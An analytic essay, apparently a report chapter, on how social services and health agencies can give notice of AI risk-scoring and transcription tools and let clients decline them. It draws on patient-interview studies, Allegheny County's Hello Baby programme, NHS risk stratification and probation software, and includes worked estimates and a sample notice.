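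Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients in three health systems. Forty-two reacted positively to models that identify suicide risk, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were against them. Many saw no difference between predicting suicide from a diagnosis and predicting cancer from smoking. Fifty found it acceptable for the health system to contact patients identified as at risk.

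Thirteen patients raised, without prompting, the possibility that contacting people could cause anxiety or even suicidal thoughts. Thirteen feared coercive treatment or legal consequences, and some of them had been through involuntary hospitalisation or a police welfare check. One patient was in both groups. One patient's first thought on hearing of a flag would be "what are you going to do to me?" A notice that explains the statistics but not what happens after a flag would leave this patient's question unanswered.

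Younger patients put more weight on permission. *Exploring the Perspectives of Pediatric Health Care Providers, Youth Patients, and Caregivers* (Dayal, 2025) reports interviews with nine young patients and one caregiver in Baltimore. They heard a story about an adolescent whom a model had flagged without the adolescent's knowledge. The interviewees considered explicit consent essential for using health information, and wanted someone to explain how the clinic collects, stores and uses it. They liked the idea that a flag could help a patient who was afraid to bring up a problem. But one said that if a patient came in with a twisted ankle and the doctor spent the visit asking about depression, the patient would feel that the doctor wasn't listening.

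These ten people don't represent teenagers. The paper gives the nine patients' ages as 8 to 25, but none can have been a child, because the mean age was 22.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The researchers also recruited some participants from an earlier study but excluded adolescents from it who had reported suicidal thoughts, the people a model would be most likely to flag.

Of the 45 health care providers in the same study, only 18 preferred to discuss a patient's risk status with the patient at the next visit, and 22 had ethical concerns about such predictions. Some of the eight providers interviewed suggested letting patients opt in or out and choose who sees their data.

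The questions in all three studies were mainly about the model, but a patient can approve of a model and still want to know when a clinic uses it. The survey and the Baltimore interviews give reasonable grounds to think that many do. They don't show how clients behave after reading a notice.

### Does notice do harm?

Some patients feared that a warning would make them worse, and clinicians could cite this as a reason not to mention the model. One patient told Yarborough and colleagues, "I feel like I might end up focusing on that too much." The researchers respond with a 2014 review, which found that asking people about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts and does not appear to increase them. The review is good evidence that clinicians can safely ask about suicide, but weaker evidence that they can safely tell someone a computer has put them in the top few percent for risk, because that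 could sound like a verdict.

Two of the three health systems had already tried the model on patients, and none of the patients interviewed there reported that their mental health had got worse. But the clinicians had deliberately not mentioned the model, so most patients didn't know that it had flagged them. The interviews therefore show that conversations about suicide went fairly well, but not how patients would have reacted to being told about the flag. Yarborough and colleagues also cite a study in which 102 psychiatric inpatients read three imagined ways of introducing such a programme and rarely reacted badly, though reading about an imagined patient is easier than hearing about oneself.

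An agency can avoid much of this risk by separating the general notice from the conversation about a particular flag. Every client receives the notice before the model has flagged anyone. It explains only that the clinic uses the model, so it reveals nothing about a client's own risk. A clinician discusses any flag later, and can ask how the person is and explain that most flagged people do not attempt suicide.

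Loss of trust is harder to dismiss. One of the 62 patients warned that people may hide things because they fear hospitalisation, and a client who has just read that software examines questionnaire answers has a new reason to answer "never". The counsellor then loses information, and so does the model. But hiding the tool can also damage trust, because clients may find out. If, to use invented figures, an honest notice at the start drives away 3 clients in 100, while 30 in 100 of those who discover a hidden tool leave, hiding it would lose fewer clients only if less than a tenth discovered it. An agency might be able to keep the secret that well, but it would be keeping clients' trust by withholding something many of them want to know, which is a bad choice, especially for a counselling service.

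Long notices do overload people, as critics complain. A parent whom investigators have just visited is frightened and already has papers to read, and a new counselling client may have a stack of forms. The remedy is a short first page, with more detail for those who ask. In the most hurried cases, the agency should explain only what the tool predicts, who decides and what the client may refuse, and leave the rest for a later conversation.

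An agency could test much of this itself by giving every client the notice but randomly varying the version, for example a page alone or a page with a short explanation from the counsellor. It could then compare how many clients understand the notice, come back, and report suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire. A small service would struggle to detect effects on attendance. If 80% of clients normally come to the first appointment, detecting a drop to 75% with one version would take about 1,100 clients per group, and detecting a drop to 70% would take about 290. Differences in understanding are likely to be larger, so a small service should start with those.

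### When, by whom and in what form

Barsky would have clinicians tell clients about the software as early as when they schedule the first session, so that nobody learns at the last minute that it is recording or analysing them. Early notice also lets clients think about it away from the person who is about to assess them. If a client objects, for example because of past trauma, a pending court case or fear of how authorities might use the recording, he would have the clinician offer traditional note-taking.

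Some tools run without an appointment. HealthPartners, one of the health systems in the interview study, ran the suicide model once a month over the records of members in a case management programme, and case managers phoned those in the top 2.5%. People have to be told about such a tool when they join the programme, or by letter before the first run. Except in an emergency, notice should come before a tool's first use. If a child or a suicidal caller is in immediate danger, the worker deals with that first and explains the software later.

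Clients would learn to ignore a notice repeated at every visit. The agency should repeat it when the tool starts to affect a new decision or a new group of people, when it uses new data or predicts something different, when other people begin to see the result, or when the agency finds many more errors than it disclosed in the notice. In 2025, for example, ACS extended its model to families on a track called CARES. Those families would have needed a notice then, even if ACS had told everyone else years before. Clients who stay for years should get a reminder perhaps once a year, and young clients need a new explanation when they reach the age at which they make their own decisions about care.

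A receptionist can mention the tool while booking and send the page, but someone the client knows should explain the tool. The 62 patients strongly preferred to hear about their own risk from a therapist they had an established relationship with, and they cared most that the person had training in talking about suicide. Whoever gives the notice also needs a colleague who can help with harder questions. Allegheny's callers can't see the data behind the list, so without such a colleague they can do little for a parent who thinks the county has mixed her up with someone else.

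Patients disagreed about how they should be told. Some wanted to talk face to face, because a clinician can see how the patient is taking it. Others preferred an email, which would give them time to think and let them choose when to answer. Sending the page beforehand and talking about it at the first session serves both groups. Several of the Baltimore providers expected young patients to object to their parents learning about a flag. The service should therefore write separate versions for the young person and the parent, and agree with both at the start on what the parent will be told.

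### A sample notice

The notice below is for a fictional counselling service that uses a suicide-risk model and lets clients decline it. A real service using this notice would have to replace the error figure with its own.

> We use a computer program to help us notice clients who may be at risk of suicide. Before each appointment, it checks your questionnaire answers, diagnoses, medicines and past visits. It does not read your counsellor's notes. It estimates the chance that you will attempt suicide in the next 90 days. The program is often wrong. Of every 100 people it flags, about 95 do not attempt suicide in that time. It also misses some people who do. Only your counsellor and their supervisor see the result. If it flags you, your counsellor will talk with you and then decide what help to offer. We never call the police or send anyone to hospital because of a flag alone. You can say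 no to the program at any time, or ask a question about it, by telling us or calling [number]. If you say no, you will keep your counsellor and appointments, and your counsellor will assess you without the program.

The sentence about the police and hospital addresses the fear of coercion that 13 of the interviewed patients had. A service should print it only if it is true, and should include the promise about refusing only if it has a working human-only assessment.

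Dayal's team gave participants four questions to check their understanding before they agreed to take part in the research. A counselling service could manage with three, which the counsellor asks aloud at the first session:

1. If the program flags someone, how likely is it that they will attempt suicide in the next 90 days? (Unlikely: about 95 in 100 do not.)
2. Who decides what help you get? (The counsellor.)
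3. What changes in your counselling if you say no to the program? (The counsellor assesses you without it. Everything else stays the same.)

Clients should answer questions about the notice in their own words, because about half of those who guess at a yes-or-no question will get it right. The questions are meant to check whether the notice is clear, so a client who gets one wrong should hear a better explanation and must not lose the appointment. The service should count the mistakes. If 9 of the first 30 clients believe that refusing would mean losing their counsellor, the share among all clients is probably between 17% and 48%, and the service should rewrite the paragraph about refusing before it gives the notice to anyone else.

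## Building a way to decline AI assessment

If a counselling service lets clients decline its suicide-risk program, it has to keep the program away from the records of those who do, and a counsellor has to assess them some other way. Few laws require this, so most agencies that let clients decline will do so because they think they should. *A health conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject* (2024) points out that the traditional rights of patients do not include a right to refuse automated medical decisions, and a Californian business does not have to offer an opt-out if it offers an appeal.

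### Why clients should be able to refuse

Holm (2024), a bioethicist, lists the rights patients may need when AI is used in their care. At a minimum, he wants them to know that AI was involved and what data it used. He also sees a need for rights to contest the result, get a second opinion, and refuse AI in favor of "human only" care.

Ploug and Holm give several reasons for a right to refuse. Doctors help patients work out what matters to them, and some patients won't want software to shape that conversation. AI systems can be biased, and neither the patient nor the doctor can easily see how they reach a result. Patients may also have reasonable worries about AI's long-term effects on health care.

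The worry about hidden bias applies best to risk assessment, because a client often knows why an old record is misleading but has no way to explain this to a model. The worry about the future of health care is harder to apply, because if the right to decline depends on having reasonable reasons, a worker has to judge each client's politics or religion. It is simpler to base the right on people's say over their own care, which already lets patients refuse an operation without defending the decision.

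The right to decline has limits. A clinician need not agree to an assessment that would do the client needless harm, and an agency need not honour a refusal that would deprive other clients of help they are entitled to. A parent who refuses a score may also be refusing for a baby who cannot choose. This is a serious objection to letting parents block an investigation, but a much weaker one when the score only leads to an offer of help, which the parent could turn down anyway.

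The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary, led by Ploug, that calls for rights to give or withdraw consent to AI diagnosis and to get a second opinion. A second opinion may catch a model's mistake, but it does not help a client who objects to the model processing their history at all. In *Ability to Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making*, Gooding and colleagues insist that people must be able to opt out where mental health data is concerned.

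### What the client declines

If a form has only one box, marked "I do not want AI", the worker can't tell which uses the client is refusing. A client who objects to being recorded may accept a risk score, and another may accept both but not want a software company to train its models on their file. Gooding and colleagues warn that opting out will not always be clear-cut, because people encounter AI systems in many ways. The agency should list each use separately and decide what will stop when a client refuses it.

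| The client declines | The agency must | The agency may still |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Keep the client's records out of the model's run | Let a worker read the same records |
| Summaries and drafts | Have a worker read the file and write the assessment | Use ordinary search and spell-checking |
| Recording | Leave the recorder off | Keep the worker's own notes |
| Reuse of data | Leave the client out of training and research data | Keep the records the law requires |

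Clients can't decline a use of their data that they don't know about, and one use can lead to another. In Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme, a referral from the risk model came with a note of any other addresses and phone numbers the county held for the household, according to the county's *Implementation Guide* (2022) for family centre staff. In the guide's example, these came from the city's housing authority. A family that declines the scoring also avoids this sharing, because the model then produces no referral. But a mother deciding whether to decline might care more about who gets her phone number than about the prediction.

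### Opt-in or opt-out

Hello Baby scores families unless they decline. Amy Malen, the county official who oversees the programme, explained the opt-out design in Pittsburgh Magazine's *A Helping Hand for New Parents in Allegheny County*. "Very few people opt in to an opt-in mechanism," she said, because they don't read the text that asks them to tick a box.

She is probably right. But people who don't read an invitation to opt in won't read an invitation to opt out either, and under an opt-out the county treats their silence as permission. Suppose that 90% of the 13,000 families who have a baby in the county each year would accept the scoring, and that 30% of families read and answer a card, whatever their view:

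| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Willing families scored | 3,510 | 11,700 |
| Willing families missed | 8,190 | 0 |
| Unwilling families scored | 0 | 910 |

The opt-out's advantage is much less clear once the county considers what the 8,190 missed families would lose. If the model would flag 5% of them for the most intensive help, about 410 would miss an offer. The county therefore has to weigh 910 unwanted scores against 410 missed offers, not against 8,190 missed families.

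Deborah Daro, a child abuse prevention researcher who reviewed the programme's ethics for the county, questioned this "passive consent". She considered it appropriate only if the risk to the participant is minimal and written permission is impractical. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services answered in its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) that running the model "commits clients to nothing", since families can still turn down the services. Daro had also asked whether the county's institutional review board, which would approve research on people, had accepted the approach. The department replied that the county had no such board.

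The department's answer is correct about the services, but a family may also object to how the score could be used later. Richard Wexler runs a group critical of child protection agencies. In a post on the group's blog, quoted in Pittsburgh Magazine, he warned that no institutional safeguard prevents the county from later using the scores in child protection, perhaps after a child abuse tragedy in a family the model had flagged. The county has pledged to use the model only for voluntary support, and the risk to families is minimal only as long as it keeps that pledge.

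Asking parents directly is better than either kind of card. Daro expected outreach workers to speak to at least 80% of new parents in hospital. If the workers asked each of those parents for a yes or no and sent an opt-out card to the rest, the number of unwilling families scored would fall from 910 to about 180. At two minutes each, the 10,400 conversations would take about 350 hours a year. Some mothers will say yes a day after giving birth just to end the conversation, so parents who say yes should still get the card.

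A counselling service has less excuse for treating silence as consent, because a counsellor talks to every client anyway. It should ask clients first, at least before recording them or using a model to analyse what they write. An opt-out makes sense where an agency doesn't talk to most of the people it scores, the score can only lead to an offer, and the notice reaches people.

### Risk stratification in the NHS

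General practices in England also rely on an opt-out. Many use risk stratification software on GP and hospital records to find patients likely to need emergency hospital care. The practice can then offer those patients a care plan or a nurse visit.

Practices don't seek explicit consent for risk stratification. To do so, they would have to contact every registered patient, and the frailest, whom the software is meant to find, would be among the least likely to reply. Data protection law lets a practice use the data for its official task without consent. The practice also owes patients a duty of confidentiality, but section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allows the health secretary to lift that duty where asking for consent is impractical. Ministers first approved this for risk stratification in 2013.

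A patient who objects tells the practice, which adds a code to the patient's record to keep it out of the software. The better-known national data opt-out, which patients can set online, covers research and planning. It generally does not stop a practice from looking for its own patients who need care, so someone who sets it may wrongly believe the scoring has stopped. Patients who object keep their ordinary care but may miss an offer of extra help, unless a doctor or nurse who knows them thinks to offer it.

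English GP practices have better grounds than Allegheny County for not asking permission first. Patients expect a GP to use their medical records to look after them, whereas few new mothers would expect a baby programme to look up whether they have been in jail. But the county gives better notice, because it sends each family a card and waits, while a practice usually relies on a privacy notice that patients have to find for themselves.

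### Hello Baby from the birth to the score

Families should first hear of Hello Baby from hospital staff or their doctor. The hospital's handout explains how to opt out. When the state sends the county the birth record, the county posts a card to the address on it. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, families have two weeks after receiving the card to decline. They can also opt out on the programme's website or by calling the department's helpline. The department expected to run the model four to six weeks after the birth.

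A family that declines can still get help. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) explains that hospitals, child welfare staff and publicly funded childcare providers can refer a family with its consent. Parents can also refer themselves, though few do. The department told its reviewers that it kept the older referral routes so families who opt out could still reach the services they need.

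The department also rejected a suggestion to deny the opt-out to families with an open child welfare case, and gave them the same opt-out as everyone else. In *Hello Baby Ethical Review* (2019), Daro had suggested that the county could automatically place these families in the most intensive tier and, if it did, should not offer them the opt-out.

This is a good design because the family can refuse before the score exists, and a later refusal can't make a worker forget a score they have already seen. The weak point is that families may not get the card. The county can't tell when a card arrives, so it can't be sure when the two weeks are up. The guide for family centres warns that the address on the birth record may be out of date by the time of the referral. The hospital handout is a backup, but Lysy reports that hospital staff were overwhelmed during the pandemic and may not have given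 the programme's materials to every family.

If 20% of families miss the handout and 10% of cards don't arrive, and the two are unrelated, 2% of families, or 260 a year, get no notice before the model runs. The two are probably related, which would make the number higher. The model Daro reviewed also counted a parent's spells of homelessness, so the families it was most likely to flag were among those least likely to get their post. The county could reduce this problem by also sending a text message and by holding back the score of any family whose card is returned undelivered.

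The software also has to match each refusal to the right records. A newborn may appear in the county's case system as "Baby Girl" because the parents had not chosen a name when the hospital completed the birth record. A refusal card with only the child's name could then fail to stop the score. Printing a code on each card would solve this. The software should check the list of refusals before it gathers any data. Staff can test the software by adding a few invented families who have refused and confirming that none gets a score.

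### The model for hospital referrals

In October 2023, the county added a second model for families referred by hospitals. It needs no birth record, so it can score families as soon as they are referred, and staff can direct them to the right service without waiting weeks. Families have two weeks to decline after receiving the postcard, but the postcard still goes out a few weeks after the birth, so the model scores these families before that period ends.

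Families may have had another chance to refuse, because a hospital needs a family's consent to refer it. If the social worker explains that the county will run a model on the family's records and the mother agrees, she has opted in, which protects her better than the card does. If the social worker only offers nappies and a home visit, the mother has agreed to a referral without knowing about the score. The county also began offering families a $25 gift card for signing up at the hospital, which gives a tired parent another reason to say yes quickly.

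The county does not appear to have published what hospital staff tell parents about the second model, or whether a parent can accept the referral and refuse the score. It could use one question on the referral form to tell parents about the model and let them refuse the score. A parent who refuses could still go to a family centre, where a worker would talk with her to find out what she needs.

### What the county keeps

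In its FAQ, the department promises that information from the algorithm "will not be kept on file either electronically or in hard copy". But in its reply to the reviewers the same year, it says that it runs the model in a database in its data warehouse, and that such databases "will be maintained permanently for all clients for whom scores are calculated", for research and validation. The county's Hello Baby web page still linked to the FAQ in July 2026.

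These statements can't both be true as written. In the FAQ, the department may have meant that it would not keep scores in its caseworkers' system, since it told the reviewers that scores would stay in the database and that only analysts could see them. But a parent reading "not kept on file either electronically" would reasonably conclude that the department keeps no record of the score.

The department has a good reason to keep scores for a while, because nobody can check a prediction without a record of it. The model predicts removal by a child's third birthday, so that reason lapses after about four years, and the county could then delete the score or remove the names from it. Michael Veale, the other ethics reviewer, recommended deleting scores that the county had no plans to use and keeping any research copies separately. The department replied that it would not share scores with service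 providers, which does not address deletion.

The missing deletion date matters to families that return the card after the deadline. Unlike families that return it in time, they have a score, and although they can turn down the services, the department describes no way to have the score removed. An agency should delete the score when a late refusal arrives, or at least tell the client that it can't.

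### An assessment of equal quality

A client who declines AI assessment still needs to be assessed, and Hello Baby's alternative routes don't guarantee that. The model covers every family that has not opted out, but the other routes depend on a nurse noticing a problem or a parent asking for help.

Other programmes for new parents have long used interviews, which the county could offer to families who decline. Daro describes staff asking about past abuse, violence at home, drug use, mental health, housing and support from friends. Some programmes add up the answers by hand and offer help above a cut-off, such as 40 points on one American checklist. An interviewer can learn whether a mother has a doctor and someone to call at night, which Hello Baby's records don't show. But interviews depend on what parents are willing to disclose. Daro expects parents with a child welfare history to be the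 most guarded, and they may also be the most likely to decline the model.

When a client declines AI assessment, the agency can promise an equally qualified worker with enough time to read the file, the same choice of services and the same waiting time. It can't promise equal accuracy, because a good model may detect things that a worker misses. In the Colorado trial, children seem to have done better when workers had the score. If the agency thinks the tool improves its assessments, it should tell clients so before they decide.

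If the tool also sorts the queue, the service needs to plan where to place cases without a score, so that people who decline are not penalized by being put last or rewarded by being put first. A worker can give each unscored case a quick rating and place it among scored cases with similar ratings, with the same maximum wait.

The worker must also not have seen the model's score. If a client declines after their counsellor has seen it, a colleague who hasn't should do the assessment, provided the client is willing to talk to someone else. Many clients would rather keep their own counsellor, and they should be able to choose that knowing what the counsellor has seen.

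### Recording a refusal

To respect a refusal, the agency has to record it, but the record can also harm the client. Gooding and colleagues worry that organisations will record people who opt out as "non-compliant", or draw other conclusions about them. A later worker who reads "refused risk assessment" may suspect that the family has something to hide.

The list of refusals needs only an identifier, the date and the use the client declined. The agency can store the list outside the case file and give access to the software but not to workers. The agency should not ask clients for their reasons or use a refusal as an input to any model.

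Workers may still guess that a client declined, because if every other case shows a score, a blank screen means a refusal. An agency can obscure this by hiding some scores at random, which also helps it check whether workers rely on the tool too much. If 5% of clients decline and the agency hides the scores of 5% of the rest, a blank screen means a refusal only about half the time. Hiding scores won't work where the client tells the worker directly, as in counselling, so those workers need a clear rule that a refusal is not evidence of higher or lower risk.

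Hello Baby shows how a case system can reveal more than the agency intends. The department assured parents that nothing would show that the model had picked them, because families reach the services by many routes. But in the case system that the 2022 guide describes, referrals from the model carried a Hello Baby icon and listed the risk model as their source. The icon appeared in the same column as the exclamation mark for families under a court order to attend. Family centre staff could not see the score, but they knew it had been high enough for a referral.

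The guide also instructs staff to close the case as "Not Interested" when a family turns down the services, and to choose a reason, such as "Member(s) Refused Services". Staff use the same status, with a different reason, for families they could not reach after three attempts. Someone who later sees only the status could mistake a mother who had changed her phone number for one who had refused help.

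### Changing one's mind

Clients may change their minds in either direction. Hello Baby lets families who opted out join later through the website or the helpline. The county's 2023 update describes a mother who declined services in hospital but accepted them when an outreach worker contacted her later. She said she did not usually accept handouts but needed the help this time.

Withdrawing a client from a tool takes more work than enrolling them. The agency has to cancel future runs, hide earlier scores and summaries from workers, and tell any vendor to stop using the client's data. It should promise a deadline, perhaps five working days, and confirm when it has finished. It cannot easily remove the client's influence from a model already trained on their data, and it should say so on the form.

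A past decision may also rest on the score. If the client has already lost a service, a worker should assess the case again without the tool. If the score only led to a home visit that went well, there is probably nothing to redo.

### How many families decline, and what it costs

The county does not appear to have published how many families have opted out of Hello Baby's scoring. In 2023 it reported that no family had objected to being contacted, but that does not show how many returned cards it received. A 2024 presentation by the programme's evaluators, *Hello Baby: Evaluation Strategy and Early Findings*, lists 313 of 12,062 births in 2021 as "tier 0" without explaining the label. For 202 of the 313, the next recorded event after the birth was involvement with Hello Baby, so most of these families probably did not want to be left alone.

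Counting the families who opt out would be useful even if there were very few. If 1% opt out, either nearly everyone is content or hardly anyone has read the card, and calling a few families would show which. Daro proposed printing the hospital's name on each card so that the county could compare hospitals and see, without identifying anyone, whether certain kinds of parents were more likely to refuse.

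Without a count of opt-outs, their effect can only be estimated from assumed rates. Hello Baby's model flags 5% of about 13,000 births, or 650 families. At the precision the developers measured, 129 of those families would have a child removed by the age of three. If 5% of the flagged families opted out at random, the model would miss about 6 of the 129. If 15% did, it would miss about 19.

Those families would not all have received help, however. Lery and Benatar (2026), in *Hello Baby: Implementing and Adapting a Prevention Initiative*, report that by 2023 outreach staff had successfully contacted 79% of families in the most intensive tier, and that 41% of the families they reached enrolled. If the 129 behave like the rest of that tier, the figures are:

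| | Nobody opts out | 5% opt out | 15% opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged families who would later lose a child | 129 | 123 | 110 |
| Of these, staff reach | 102 | 97 | 87 |
| Of these, enrol | 42 | 40 | 36 |

An opt-out rate of 5% means about two fewer enrolments a year among the families at greatest risk, and a rate of 15% means about six fewer. The true loss is probably smaller, because someone who returns a card to refuse the scoring is unlikely to accept three years of home visits, and hospital staff may still refer some of these families. The programme loses 27 of the 129 because staff can't reach them, and another 60 because they say no. Better outreach could enrol more families than abolishing the opt-out would. After the county centralised its outreach in 2022, the share of referred families who enrolled rose from 24% to 37%, although other changes may have contributed.

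Refusals may not be random. If families who would later lose a child were twice as likely to opt out as flagged families in general, an overall opt-out rate of 15% would make the model miss 39 of the 129. This is plausible because parents who have dealt with child protection before have more reason to distrust the county. This risk is the best argument for having a nurse ask about needs in person.

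The downside also depends on whether enrolling helps. *Hello Baby: Reducing Contact with Child Protective Services* (Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou, 2026) found no effect on foster care placements, although investigations and substantiated investigations fell after the launch. The model predicts something very close to foster care placement, so there is no evidence yet that reaching those 42 families prevents removals.

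The fall in investigations is still some evidence of benefit. Daro had feared that more home visits would lead to more reports to child protection, but the overall figures fell. However, this is a before-and-after comparison that spans the pandemic, and the evaluators want to see the results last before making a stronger causal claim. On this evidence, the few families who decline lose a chance of help that may or may not work, which is a weak reason to deny everyone the choice to decline.

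### Biased data, staff time and worse service

Developers worry that refusals will bias the data. Suppose 1,000 families belong to a group that distrusts the county, and 50 of them would have a child removed. If 200 families refuse to let the county use their data, including 20 of those 50, the remaining data will show 30 removals among 800 families. A model trained on that data would put the group's removal rate at 3.75% instead of 5%, and would tend to underestimate the risk for the families who stayed in.

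Letting people decline can bias the data, but the data are also biased when everyone is included. They miss families who avoid public services and give more weight to families whom officials watch closely. An agency can reduce the new bias by asking for consent to scoring and research separately, since some people who don't want a score will let researchers use their records without their names. It can also compare total removals in each group with the number the model predicted. If many people in a group refuse, the agency should ask why before it looks for a statistical correction.

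Managers will object to the extra staff time. A counselling service with 1,000 clients a year, 5% of whom decline, has 50 human-only assessments to do. If each takes 45 minutes longer than an assessment with the tool, the extra work is about 38 hours a year, or one working week. For Hello Baby, a half-hour conversation with every family that declined would take 325 hours a year at a 5% refusal rate and 975 hours at 15%, which is half a full-time post. A county programme can afford that, but it could be too much for a small charity, which might do better not to buy the tool. Part of the cost is unavoidable, because any agency needs workers who can assess clients without the tool when it breaks down.

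Where the tool is good, some clients who refuse it will get worse help, and the last objection is that a caring agency should protect them from this. But adults make worse choices about their health every day, and a client who can't refuse the software may refuse the whole service or lie on the questionnaire. The agency would then know less than a counsellor could have learned by talking to the client.

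Worse service caused by neglect is harder to excuse, because the agency can measure it. Suppose 90% of clients who accept the tool see a counsellor within a week, but only 35 of the 50 who decline it do. That is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The manager should find out where the other 15 cases were delayed.

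## When a client cannot freely refuse

An opt-out designed for a voluntary service doesn't transfer easily to clients who can't freely refuse. A counselling client who dislikes the software can decline it or find another counsellor, but a mother under investigation can't find another child protection agency, and someone on probation who walks out of an assessment may have to explain it to a judge. These clients' refusal may also put somebody else at risk, and a client who fears a penalty may agree without meaning it.

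### A parent under investigation

At a hotline like Allegheny County's, the tool may run before anyone from the agency has spoken to the family, so the mother has no chance to refuse. The county could keep a standing list of refusals, but it would have to decide whose refusal counts. Dare and Gambrill (2017) explain in *Ethical Analysis*, a review the county requested, that the tool scores every child named in the call and also uses records about all the adults. If each adult could withdraw his or her own records, a violent boyfriend could remove the ones that matter most, and the child whose safety is at stake would have no say.

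Separating the software from the assessment is easy in practice. A screener can read the family's records without a score, as Allegheny's screeners did until August 2016. Dare and Gambrill still think the county may score a reported family without asking. They argue that a call gives the county more reason to look into a family than a birth alone, which gives it none, and that scoring only reported families means opening fewer people's records. They add that if the county was already entitled to the data, the tool is a "new and more effective way of doing something already permitted".

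They say the force of that last argument depends on how far the tool delivers information that a diligent screener could have found anyway. A screener could find out that a mother had used a mental health service, but only the tool calculates how much this should add to the predicted chance of a removal. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that use of county mental health programmes contributed to a higher score. Permission to read a record does not obviously include permission to make that prediction from it.

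The Allegheny County Department of Human Services decided in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) that consent was not a relevant concern, because screeners could already see the data, the county owned it, and the same staff would see the result. But Dare and Gambrill had pointed out that people have no choice about giving some of this data, such as birth records, and may have little choice about the rest if they need the service. A mother who told a clinic her history to get treatment did not, by doing so, agree to let the hotline use it.

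### A person under court supervision

People on probation in England and Wales already encounter several kinds of software. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the probation inspectorate, describes a search tool that finds related case notes even when the wording differs, and Justice Transcribe, which transcribes and summarises meetings. Justice Transcribe summarised more than 1.2 million meetings between October 2025 and July 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026).

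A right to refuse "AI" might not cover the software that affects these clients most. OASys, the service's established assessment, includes a formula that estimates the chance of reoffending from national data. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class it as a statistical tool rather than AI, so under such a right a man could stop software from writing up his meetings and still receive a computed score. If that score is too low, his former partner may be hurt, which is a serious reason to keep the score compulsory.

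Saving officers' time is a poor reason to make transcription compulsory. If a client declines, the officer can still hold the meeting and take notes by hand. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues suggest that writing notes by hand may help an officer build a relationship with the client. If 5 of an officer's 50 clients declined, and each fortnightly meeting then needed ten more minutes of writing, the officer would spend an extra 50 minutes a fortnight on notes.

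The Independent Sentencing Review, which reported to the UK government in 2025, proposed tools that would go further by analysing a person's behaviour and compliance, possibly alongside facial recognition that tracks the person in public places. Dare and Gambrill wrote their condition for a hotline, but it is useful here too. Even a diligent probation officer could not follow a client down every street, so a tool that did so would give the service a new power. A court should have to impose such tracking openly as part of the sentence.

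### A client in immediate danger

When a caller has taken an overdose, asking permission to use software wastes time, and so does running most software. The worker already knows the caller is in danger, so a forecast for the next 90 days adds nothing. If the caller has previously refused the tool, the worker can respect that refusal by sending an ambulance without opening it.

The harder case is software that finds emergencies, because it has to read each message before anyone can ask for consent. Suppose a crisis line has 30 text messages waiting and one worker, who spends four minutes on each. The last person waits almost two hours. If that person wrote "I've taken the tablets", a model that moves the message to the front could save their life. But the worker could skim all 30 messages in five minutes, at ten seconds each, so a small service can do without the model. With 600 messages,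 skimming would take 100 minutes, and the service has good reason to let the model read everything.

An emergency exception should cover only what the emergency requires. The service may use the model to reach someone sooner, but should then tell the client and should not keep the result for later assessments. The client's earlier refusal still applies to everything else.

### A child, or an adult who lacks capacity

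A parent normally decides for a young child. But in an investigation, the parent may be the person the child needs protection from, so the agency should not treat the parent's yes or no as the child's. An older child can often say whether she minds being recorded, and the worker should ask her separately.

Adults can lack the capacity for one decision and have it for another. A man with dementia may be unable to weigh up the sale of his house but able to say that he doesn't want software listening to him. If he can't understand what the software does, someone with legal authority has to decide for him, or staff have to act in his interests. His evident dislike of it should still count, and will usually be enough reason not to use it, since the worker can take notes by hand.

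CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for adult social care, reports that some English councils bar AI transcription from statutory assessments, capacity decisions and safeguarding, while others permit it in statutory work if the worker reviews the output and the person has consented. The second policy is hard to apply in a capacity assessment because it relies on consent from someone whose ability to decide is in doubt. The worker would first have to check whether the person can decide about the recording, which is a separate question from the one that prompted the visit.

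Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that AI transcription tools could give social workers much more time with people, but that outputs nobody reviews properly could have serious consequences. Transcription is a particular danger here because a summary can remove the evidence that the assessment is meant to collect. For example, a woman asked about her savings might answer "the money, it's, my son, no, the bank", and the tool might summarise this as "her son helps with her banking".

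### Can the assessment be compulsory and the software optional?

People who oppose an opt-out for involuntary clients are concerned about the person at risk. They argue that a child cannot protect herself and that the parent who might hurt her has the strongest motive to refuse, so a right to refuse would give that parent control over the evidence. The Allegheny department, quoting its reviewers, said there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure".

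Their opponents accept that the parent must submit to an assessment. But a law that lets an agency investigate doesn't make every method necessary. If a worker can do the assessment properly with the file and a visit, the agency should have to show what the child would lose without the software.

How much the child would lose is partly a factual question, and the injury admissions in the Colorado trial allow a rough estimate. Suppose a county assesses 10,000 children and the parents of 500 refuse the score. If those children resembled the ones in the trial, they would have about 17 extra admissions. The trial's margin of error runs from one or two fewer admissions to about 36 extra. The figure would be higher if parents who refuse have more to hide than the average parent, but they may just distrust the county.

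Seventeen injured children would be a serious harm to accept so that parents can refuse a risk score. On that estimate, a county with similar evidence can fairly deny the opt-out, but the estimate is shaky, and a county without such evidence for its tool is asking parents to accept it on trust. The Allegheny department also weakened its own case by describing the score as only an additional piece of information, because the less a tool contributes, the less a child loses when a parent declines it.

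When software mainly saves staff time, an agency can't cite the child's safety to justify making a frightened parent accept a recorder, unless it can show that the saved hours go to children who need them.

### The Illusion of Opting

A client may have a choice on paper and still be unable to use it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that AI makes this problem worse. "Opting" here is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for knowingly making a life-changing choice that one can't take back, and doesn't refer to opting out of software. She contrasted it with drifting, in which a person takes small steps without noticing where they lead.

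The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To make a life-changing choice, people must be able to understand, question and revise the options in front of them.
2. AI systems rank and classify those options beforehand, and can make one of them look like the only sensible course.
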